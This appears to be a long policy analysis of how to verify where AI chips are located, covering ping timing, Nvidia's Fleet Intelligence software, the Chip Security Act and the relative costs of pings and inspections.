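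Tee and Happel want to replace the private key with a fingerprint, since nobody can copy a chip's physical quirks the way they could copy a number. Their program makes different parts of the chip race one another and records the order in which they finish. Each run uses a new random number, so an owner can't store an old answer and send it again. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, the program nearly always identified the right chip.

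Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 1% creates an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that amounts to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner could also make a chip appear closer than it is by making the program run slightly faster. Tee and Happel acknowledge both problems and would have to solve them before a fingerprint could help to locate a chip.

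The CAIS Action Fund says that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of signals in fibre, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Replies in the B200 test just met this limit, but they were not signed. If signing took even one millisecond, the chip could be located only to within about 180 km. That would still show which country a chip was in for most of Malaysia or Japan, but not near some borders. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

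Better evidence may come from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which describes a planned 18-month test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will attack the verification system without showing Lucid its plans in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. One target is to detect unauthorised movement of the chips. Lucid warns that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that the system won't be good enough for a treaty.

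### Chips that do not answer

A chip can answer only if it has power and a network connection, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in storage. Some owners keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security, and the CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for those sites. Other owners would have to change their firewalls, which normally block such messages.

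A chip's failure to report its location can still be useful evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) proposes that buyers prove their chips' location within a month of shipment and regularly after that. If a large batch failed to report, the chip designer would investigate and inform BIS. This would have caught some of Megaspeed's chips, which sat boxed in a warehouse for months, though it could not have shown where they went next.

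Monthly checks are too infrequent for a treaty. By the draft treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 1.2 days, so an owner could disconnect them after one check, use them elsewhere and bring them back before the next. Daily or hourly checks would close that gap, but they would also flag many chips that had merely broken. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 250 of the world's 20 million chips would break and stop replying every day. Inspectors could not visit them all, so they would have to look for clusters of chips that had stopped replying and check a sample of the rest in storage.

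The method cannot find hidden chips, because only enrolled chips receive challenges. Requiring every new chip to report might still make it harder for owners to add to a hidden stock. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to enrol Huawei's chips.

A timely reply also does not reveal what a chip is computing or for whom. This limitation makes the method relatively acceptable to owners. In CNAS's version, owners choose when to prove a chip's location, and the chip designer gets no access to their data.

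Owners who want to reveal even less could have the chip time the landmark's replies instead. The design for more secure hardware in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would let a device work out its own location and report only that it was in a permitted area. The landmark would then also have to prove its identity. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that an owner could otherwise set up imitation Google servers inside a private data centre, and the chip would measure its distance from those.

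### Landmarks on a rival's territory

For export control, it is mostly enough to know whether a chip is outside China. Under a treaty, both the United States and China would have large numbers of permitted chips at home, and each would want to know that the other's chips were in their declared buildings. Landmarks abroad can't establish that. For a chip in Shanghai, IAPS calculated a limit of 4,848 km from Osaka, which would cover most of China's data centres, declared or not. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years but relatively imprecise.

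The parties would therefore have to rely on landmarks inside each other's countries, near the declared sites. IAPS warns that a government could more easily take over servers on its own territory, and cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent location by about 700 km.

Foster's solution is a small trusted device near the chips that would exchange signed messages with them. If the device received a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, the chip would be within 10 km by fibre or 15 km by any route. This would require very fast signing. Chips could also time one another. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which neighbouring machines keep checking that they are still together. This would expose the removal of a few chips, but not of the whole group.

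Placing a trusted device near the chips requires much of the access that remote checks were meant to avoid. Foreign inspectors would have to bring the device into the building, record its location and return from time to time to check that nobody had moved it.

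## Nvidia's tracking software and China's distrust of built-in tracking

A chip needs suitable software to respond to a landmark server. Nvidia would supply that software for about half of the world's AI chips, and it already offers customers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first presented the service as a maintenance tool, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some foreign customers to use it, to help combat smuggling. Chinese officials had long suspected that American chips sent back information about their users. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking in a chip made for the Chinese market.

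### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds Nvidia chips. The agent runs on the server's ordinary processor and sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent monitors each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks and network use. The customer sees the results on a dashboard. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it sends.

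Once a day, or on request, the software can also check a chip's integrity. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurements with its private key. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the values it expects from genuine firmware and returns a pass or fail. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it said this check works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot verify those chips this way.

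Nvidia has revealed less about how the software establishes location. TechInformed reports that it times communication with Nvidia's servers, which suggests that it measures location. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a manual procedure. A newly enrolled machine is listed as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. The guide mentions no check on the customer's choice. If Nvidia doesn't verify it, a dishonest owner could list a server in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur.

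The customer can also download the inventory as a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit. A BIS auditor should therefore get the records directly from Nvidia rather than from the company under audit.

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia described the planned service as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". Under the new requirement, neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) based outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

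The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. If Nvidia designed half of the 20 million AI chips that had shipped by late 2025, that is about 1% of its total. Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired more chips than the software covers. The requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the world's AI compute. Leaving them out is sensible for catching smugglers in South-East Asia, but a treaty would also have to cover these large American owners.

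Neoclouds have a commercial reason to consent to Nvidia's tracking software. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that honest customers in Malaysia now face another layer of checks.

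An owner can avoid tracking by removing the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could not switch off a chip that turned up in China, although it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there. That assumes the smuggler leaves the agent running, but a careful one would delete it, and Nvidia would see only that the chip had stopped reporting.

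### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, giving it less computing power than the H100 to stay within American export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for supporting documents but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such features.

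American politicians had given the regulator some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence. His plans showed that Congress might one day require such features from Nvidia, but they were not evidence that the H20 already had them.

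Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Reber argued that no one can restrict such a control to well-meaning governments, because hackers who find it can use it too. He added that an owner can't remove a flaw built into the hardware, and warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to features like those for finding a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. The CAIS Action Fund quoted Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

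Despite the statement, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies in August 2025 to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. President Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly held up these imports, then let some large technology companies buy the chips under conditions.

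It is hard to tell how much of this was about security. Discouraging purchases of American chips also helps the Chinese government get its companies to buy Chinese ones. If officials had been certain that Nvidia could shut its chips down remotely, they would have had little reason to allow any purchases. Many Chinese buyers also seem willing to take the risk, since smuggled chips, which have the same designs as legal ones, supply about a third of China's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The motive matters for a treaty because technical assurances could reduce a fear of spying but would not change a policy of supporting Chinese manufacturers.

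### What Nvidia says in public and in private

Foster says Nvidia was more positive about tracking in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said the company's representatives had told him they could technically meet the location requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill he co-sponsors. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But he said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests to confirm his account.

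The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's own public comments were less negative. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

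Only Foster's word supports his account, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. The account is still believable, since the method has reportedly worked on H100s and Nvidia has demonstrated its own location software. But Foster's account doesn't make clear whether Nvidia's staff said "we can do this" about software that shows which country an honest customer's chips are in, or about a system that a hostile government could not fool. The first would be much easier to build.

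Nvidia's public position changed that autumn. In October, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. The company gave no direct answer and called the known diversion "insignificant", a "drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. On 3 December, Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", though he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

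*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the new policy as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia can still argue that it has kept to Reber's principle, because customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and the software adds nothing to the chip. But Reber had defended such features because users could refuse them, and a foreign neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips will now have little choice about installing it.

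### The backdoor objection

Like Nvidia, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, objects to mandatory tracking. It argues that tracking could make chips less secure for everyone. Manufacturers sell the same chips to the US government, its armed forces and its allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate or disrupt those chips. Owners would also have to protect old chips long after manufacturers had lost interest in fixing them.

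The group compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip had a built-in way for law enforcement to read encrypted calls and messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that feature. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and the government lost interest in it.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip let the government read people's messages, whereas a location check needs only a signed reply and the timing of that reply. The software could be open to inspection and separate from the owner's AI work. Modern chips already use the same kind of signed statement to prove their identity to cloud customers, so the check would need no new hardware.

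This answers the Clipper comparison well. A location check holds no key to the owner's data, so a flaw in the check would not by itself expose that data. The argument is less convincing on the risk of attack, because any software that accepts outside messages can have bugs. The added risk is probably small for a data centre that already sends information to Nvidia, but larger for one its owner keeps offline.

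Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check requires, including power use and workload. This data can show when a company is training a model, and the CAIS Action Fund itself notes that power patterns could reveal this. An American customer may accept this collection in return for fewer breakdowns. A rival government would not want an American company to hold such data about its data centres, so a treaty would need a much simpler program that reported only identity and location.

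### Reporting a location and switching off a chip

Location reporting reduces the owner's secrecy but leaves the chip usable, whereas a remote kill switch could disable the chip at any moment. Some proposals would use an expiring licence, with the chip limiting or stopping its own work unless someone renews it. The difference between reporting and disabling is clearest when the owner disconnects the chip from the outside world.

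| Function | What the chip does | After the owner disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Signs a challenge so that a server can time the reply | It keeps computing, but the reports stop |
| Remote shutdown | Stops when it receives a command | It keeps computing, because no command can arrive |
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows unless somebody renews the licence | It works until the licence runs out |

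The CAIS Action Fund stresses that the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate version would order a study of ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work, and fears that a requirement to disable them could follow. Foster gave this argument some support when he told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with each licence checked before a chip can connect.

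To Beijing, a promise that American law requires only location reporting is worth little, because Congress can change the law. Nvidia could also add functions after a sale through a firmware update. The two governments could agree on one version of the firmware and use integrity checks to confirm that nobody had changed it, but they would need a joint procedure for fixing security flaws. Without that procedure, China would have to choose between running flawed firmware and accepting updates from an American company.

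### What each side has to trust

A government that lets foreign chips report their location has to trust that they report nothing else. Its engineers can read the agent's source code, but the chip itself is harder to inspect. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might use very few of them. Monitoring the data that leaves the building is easier, because a location reply should be short and always the same length.

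Even a short reply could contain hidden data. Many digital signatures include a number that the signer chooses at random, and a dishonest designer could replace it with data. If 100,000 chips each replied once an hour and hid 32 bytes in each signature, they would leak about 77 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 36 years, but an encryption key could fit in a single reply. The owner would need to keep such keys where the chip couldn't read them.

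The incoming challenge creates a different risk, because it looks random and the owner can't tell it apart from a secret shutdown code. The owner's computer could scramble each challenge with a second random number before passing it to the chip, then send that number back with the signature so that the server could still verify the reply. The server would then have no control over what reached the chip. This would block a code hidden in the challenge, but not a shutdown set to happen on a certain date.

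The government that relies on the reports, by contrast, worries about tampering, because its rival owns the building and has as much time as it likes to open a chip, change it or extract its private key. Fleet Intelligence's integrity check would expose altered firmware only if nobody had copied the key.

Some precautions that would reassure one government would worry the other. China might want to replace Nvidia's firmware with its own, but the chip would then fail the integrity check. China could instead open a random sample of chips and leave the rest untouched. Opening 100 H100s would cost about $3.4 million at their original price, which a government could easily afford. The inspection could reveal a crude addition to the hardware, but finding nothing would not prove that the design was safe.

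The governments would also have to decide who judges the results. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's service determines whether a chip passes. China is unlikely to accept an American company's verdict on whether China is keeping a treaty. If Nvidia gave both governments the values that genuine firmware should produce, each could check the signed measurements itself. Another proposal is to put the location function in separate hardware that both sides have designed or inspected.

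### Chips designed in China

No American law or Nvidia policy can make Huawei's chips report their location. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled American chips supplied about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. If so, the Chinese-designed chips that American tracking requirements would leave out supplied less than roughly two-thirds, because Chinese companies also bought H20s and other American chips legally.

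Even a much smaller share would matter. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. If Chinese-designed chips provided only a quarter of that, they would equal 500,000 H100s, several times what Barnett says one frontier training run needs. The share is also likely to grow. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026, though the publication judged Nvidia's Blackwell chips still far better than anything made in China.

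American tracking rules could speed up this change. Transformer describes the worry that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, leaving fewer chips for the United States to track. The CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite, because officials who could verify where chips went would have less reason to block sales to friendly countries. Both effects are plausible for different buyers. A Malaysian company that wants Nvidia's best chips may accept tracking to get them, but the Chinese government was already discouraging purchases of American chips before any tracking law had passed.

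A treaty would therefore need China to require location reporting from its own manufacturers, and the United States would then have to trust tracking built by a Chinese company. Huawei would put the private keys in its chips and keep the list of matching public keys. It could give the same key to two chips, one in a declared data centre and the other in a hidden one, and have only the declared chip answer challenges. American officials could not detect the copy by timing replies. They would need a reliable count of the chips Huawei had made, which is another reason to have foreign inspectors in its factories.

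## The US Chip Security Act, and what each method would cost

The Chip Security Act would make American companies track the chips they export, though American law can't make Huawei track its own. Members of Congress have been revising the bill since May 2025, and in December 2026 negotiators added it to the annual defence bill. The Act allows several ways of checking where a chip is, including inspections and timed replies, so the Commerce Department would have to decide what to require and from whom. The methods differ in how easily an owner can cheat and in how fast their costs rise with the number of chips and sites.

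### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill of the same name (U.S. House, 2025) with seven co-sponsors, including Bill Foster and three other Democrats.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote. The committee may have voted by voice first and recorded names afterwards. Bloomberg Government also links the bill's new urgency to the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder a week earlier over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. Committee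 chairman Brian Mast wanted assurance that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Supporters then looked to attach the Chip Security Act to a bill that was sure to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By July, senators planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to their version of the defence bill, according to a news report in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, the day Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chair, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

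The text of the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December and runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that these measures gained momentum after lawmakers examined Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three chip bills in the defense bill.

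On 9 December the Act was not yet law. The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day, and both chambers had to vote on it before it could go to the president. The House could vote that week.

Negotiators may also have changed the Act's terms. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another chip bill, the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June, contains a full version of the Chip Security Act from late in the process. That version stays close to what the committee passed in March.

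### Which chips the Act would cover

The June text covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that already need a licence for some destinations under US export rules. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. Anyone who exports such a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country would have to secure it with a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

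The Act would not apply to chips in the United States, where about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went, according to Epoch AI's figures. The other 28%, or about 5.6 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, is already abroad. The requirement would apply to those chips only when they changed hands or crossed another border, so in its first years it would mostly cover new exports.

Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, would also be exempt. This matters because China also gets chips illegally in ways other than smuggling finished ones. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, mentions allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A rule for tracking American exports would not have stopped those orders.

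Chips that Nvidia sells to China legally would need a location mechanism too. The defence bill would bar Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for 18 months, but Washington has so far allowed exports of the older H200 case by case. An American law requiring a location check on every H200 would give Beijing a better reason to refuse them than its suspicions about the H20 did.

### Four ways to comply

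Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved address would count as a mechanism. The text doesn't specify who must carry them out, so an inventory could be a visit by an outside auditor or a list compiled by the owner's staff, unless Commerce sets a stricter rule.

Attestations are statements by a company that it still has all its chips. Only companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that Commerce judges reliable could make them. They would have to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could therefore vouch for chips in a foreign data centre that it runs, but a server maker couldn't vouch for machines it had sold, because the buyer controls them.

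Ping-based location verification would also qualify if it used a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware. Any other method or combination of methods would qualify if Commerce found it able to show "with significant confidence" that nobody had diverted the chip.

Sources disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for leaving the choice to companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March version as leaving it to Commerce. The June text supports Rehman's reading, since it allows Commerce to require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. For example, Commerce could accept attestations from Amazon and demand pings from a little-known data-centre company in Malaysia. It could also let every company choose, at least at first.

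### How the bill changed

The May 2025 bill was shorter and stricter. It required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days and did not list acceptable methods. A later U.S. House draft from the summer of 2025 added audits and company certifications, and a draft that Huizenga filed with the U.S. House (2025) at the end of August allowed a year instead of 180 days. These changes loosened the bill well before the committee voted on it.

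| | May 2025 | March and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Accepted methods | Any technical or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, attestations, pings or another method Commerce accepts |
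| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that the chip is not in a destination of concern, including through tampering |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | Yes in March; left to Commerce in June |
| Stronger mechanisms | Assessment within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Assessment within two years; Commerce may require them |
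| Registry of exported chips | Optional | Optional |

The 2026 versions would broaden the reporting duty in one way and narrow it in another. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter would have had to report only if it received credible information, so if a chip stopped replying and nobody knew why, the exporter could have argued that it had none. The 2026 versions would make a failed check grounds for a report once the company had had reasonable time to repair the mechanism. But their location test covers only whether the chip is in a forbidden country. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would have triggered a report under the 2025 bill but might not under the 2026 versions.

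A small change in the bill's wording between March and June could matter more. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, while the June text says the rule "may include" one. Under the June text, Commerce could require pings without requiring anyone to tell BIS when a ping fails.

If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms by July 2027 and draft rules by September. The requirement and the final rule would follow by December 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and until about the end of 2030 to require them if it chose to. Rehman considers this far too slow given the pace of AI, but notes that these are deadlines and Commerce could finish sooner.

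Until Commerce requires those stronger mechanisms, it can demand only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. It might therefore have to wait to require a better method developed in 2027. The March version required the first mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text ties that requirement to the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so an administration that disliked tracking could recommend very little.

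Commerce could also waive any requirement if it finds that tracking places an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicts with national security, and leaves a problem with untracked foreign chips that Commerce's other powers can't solve. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

The 2025 bill, which didn't mention kill switches, included a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The June text drops that study and adds that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Under another clause, the Act can't be read as requiring Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks.

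On a plain reading, the Act's clause on backdoors, kill switches and spyware limits what the Act itself directs Commerce to do, and a separate clause leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" these features. The clause rebuts the charge that the Act requires kill switches, but a company could still build one.

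### Arguments over whether tracking would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. Industry groups had raised similar concerns in a July 2025 letter, described by Transformer, which called tracking "burdensome" and asked for a review of its feasibility. Later versions of the bill largely meet that request by requiring a report on feasibility and cost before the rules and mandating only feasible techniques. If pings proved impossible for some sites, Commerce could accept audits, which nobody considers technically infeasible. The charge that tracking is untested is fairer, because the published trials cover so few chips.

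Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, since chips sit inside servers in buildings that outsiders know little about, and that a location means little without context. The Act doesn't require real-time tracking, and a daily check can be done without knowledge of the building. The point about context is stronger, because a chip can stay in Singapore while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. According to McGuire, the defence bill addresses remote use separately, by making Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. Location pings could not enforce that requirement.

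The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the worry that tracking would give hackers something new to attack. Its paper *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also objects that attaching the Act to the defence bill hinders debate. The security objection applies to pings but hardly to audits, which add nothing to the chip. The objection about procedure is partly right. Versions of the Act had been public for 19 months and a committee had voted on one, but members of the House received the final text inside a 4,000-page bill that they might have to vote on within days. Under those conditions, members could easily miss an edit as small as changing "includes" to "may include".

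CSIS and others warn that the Act could push buyers towards foreign chipmakers. Under the June text, Commerce must assess foreign competition every year and may recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. A Malaysian company that now waits months for a licence might accept tracking in exchange for a quicker answer.

Support has come from groups that rarely campaign together. CAIS Action Fund, which worries about catastrophic risks from AI, favours the bill partly because audits would let offline data centres comply. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, signed a letter urging House leaders to keep strong chip controls in the defence bill. They all want to keep chips from China, which is a much narrower aim than letting China check where America's chips are.

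### "Periodic" audits

Rehman, a blogger who supports tracking and claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill's audit requirement as too weak. The bill requires only that audits be "periodic", which would allow an auditor to announce each visit in advance. An owner who knows the date can return missing chips or set out dummies.

Suppose auditors visit a site four times a year and an owner lends its chips to a forbidden user for 30 days. If the auditors choose their days at random and arrive unannounced, the chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days is 1 − (1 − 30/365)<sup>4</sup>, or about 29%. For a 90-day loan, the chance rises to 68%. If the owner knows the dates, it can lend the chips between visits, and the chance falls to roughly zero even though the number and price of the audits stay the same.

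The wording allows Commerce to insist on surprise visits. Commerce could define "periodic" strictly in its rules, and the June text separately lets it verify the location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate. It could also make buyers accept surprise audits as a condition of sale, though the host government would still have to consent. The June text provides for some conflicts with host countries by requiring Commerce to propose how its rules would apply in countries that restrict the export of data.

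### Why CSET prefers pings, with inspections to follow up

The Act leaves the choice of method to Commerce. CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the methods on verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (whether the method places the chip precisely enough), security (whether it resists cheating) and repeatability (whether it can be used again the next month at reasonable cost).

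CSET favours pings and physical inspections. Each of the other options has an obvious weakness on at least one criterion. Satellite positioning is easy to fake. Inventory-management software can be checked every hour, but the owner controls the machine it runs on and may be able to edit its records. In a mail-in inspection, the owner removes a chip and posts it to an examiner. The examiner can confirm that the chip is genuine but not where it was running the week before, and no company would post thousands of working chips every few months.

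In a video inspection, an auditor can direct somebody with a camera to a randomly chosen rack and ask to see a serial number. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a cheaper alternative to a visit, but warn that an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. They suggest using timed replies first, then ordering a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

CSET recommends much the same combination of pings and inspections, without the video. A ping can't show why a chip isn't responding, but an inspector can check whether the machines are broken, a cable is disconnected or the racks are empty. Inspectors can't visit every building, so they would use the pings to choose the few that need a visit.

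### What the methods would cost

A companion cost-benefit analysis, summarised on CSET's *export controls* page, finds pings more cost-effective than inspections, ideally with a small number of inspections as well. The main study describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

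These judgements can be reconciled, because a working ping scheme is only one part of an enforcement system. IAPS thought a few dozen landmark servers would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. If 40 rented servers cost $5,000 a year each, three years would cost $600,000. The remaining $400,000 would pay for perhaps two years of one engineer's time. That could be enough if the chips already hold suitable keys and the chipmaker adapts its own software. But the budget would not cover helping thousands of customers change their firewalls, investigating chips that don't reply, or sending inspectors to Malaysia.

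The number of chips has little effect on the cost of the servers. By Epoch AI's figures, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States and China. If each counts as one chip and answers 20 pings a day, the landmarks handle 72 million replies a day, or about 830 a second. Sending the 20 pings every hour instead would raise that to 20,000 a second, or 500 for each of 40 servers, which is an ordinary load for a web service. Doubling the number of chips might mean renting a few more machines.

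Inspection costs depend mainly on the number of sites and visits. At 5,000 chips a site, the same chips would fill 720 sites. The IAEA's average of roughly $50,000 per field visit is a reasonable starting point, though counting chips needs no laboratory and might cost less. At that rate, visiting every site once a year would cost $36 million, and visiting four times a year would cost $144 million, about as much as the IAEA spends on verification worldwide.

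A complete ping system would also need staff to check on chips that stop responding. At a fault rate of 0.45% a year, about 16,200 of the 3.6 million chips would fail and stop responding each year. If checking the paperwork for each takes an hour, the work would occupy eight people full-time and cost $1.6 million a year at $200,000 each. The table below includes this cost and assumes that good accuracy everywhere takes 500 landmark servers, costing $2.5 million a year, and that one site in 20 gives suspicious results. These figures are illustrative and aren't CSET's. They exclude the chipmakers' development costs and the owners' time.

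| Scheme | How often each site is checked | Yearly cost, 720 sites | Yearly cost, 1,440 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visit to every site once a year | Once a year | $36 million | $72 million |
| A visit to every site each quarter | Four times a year | $144 million | $288 million |
| Pings alone | Daily | $4 million | $6 million |
| Pings, with visits to one site in 20 | Daily | $6 million | $9 million |

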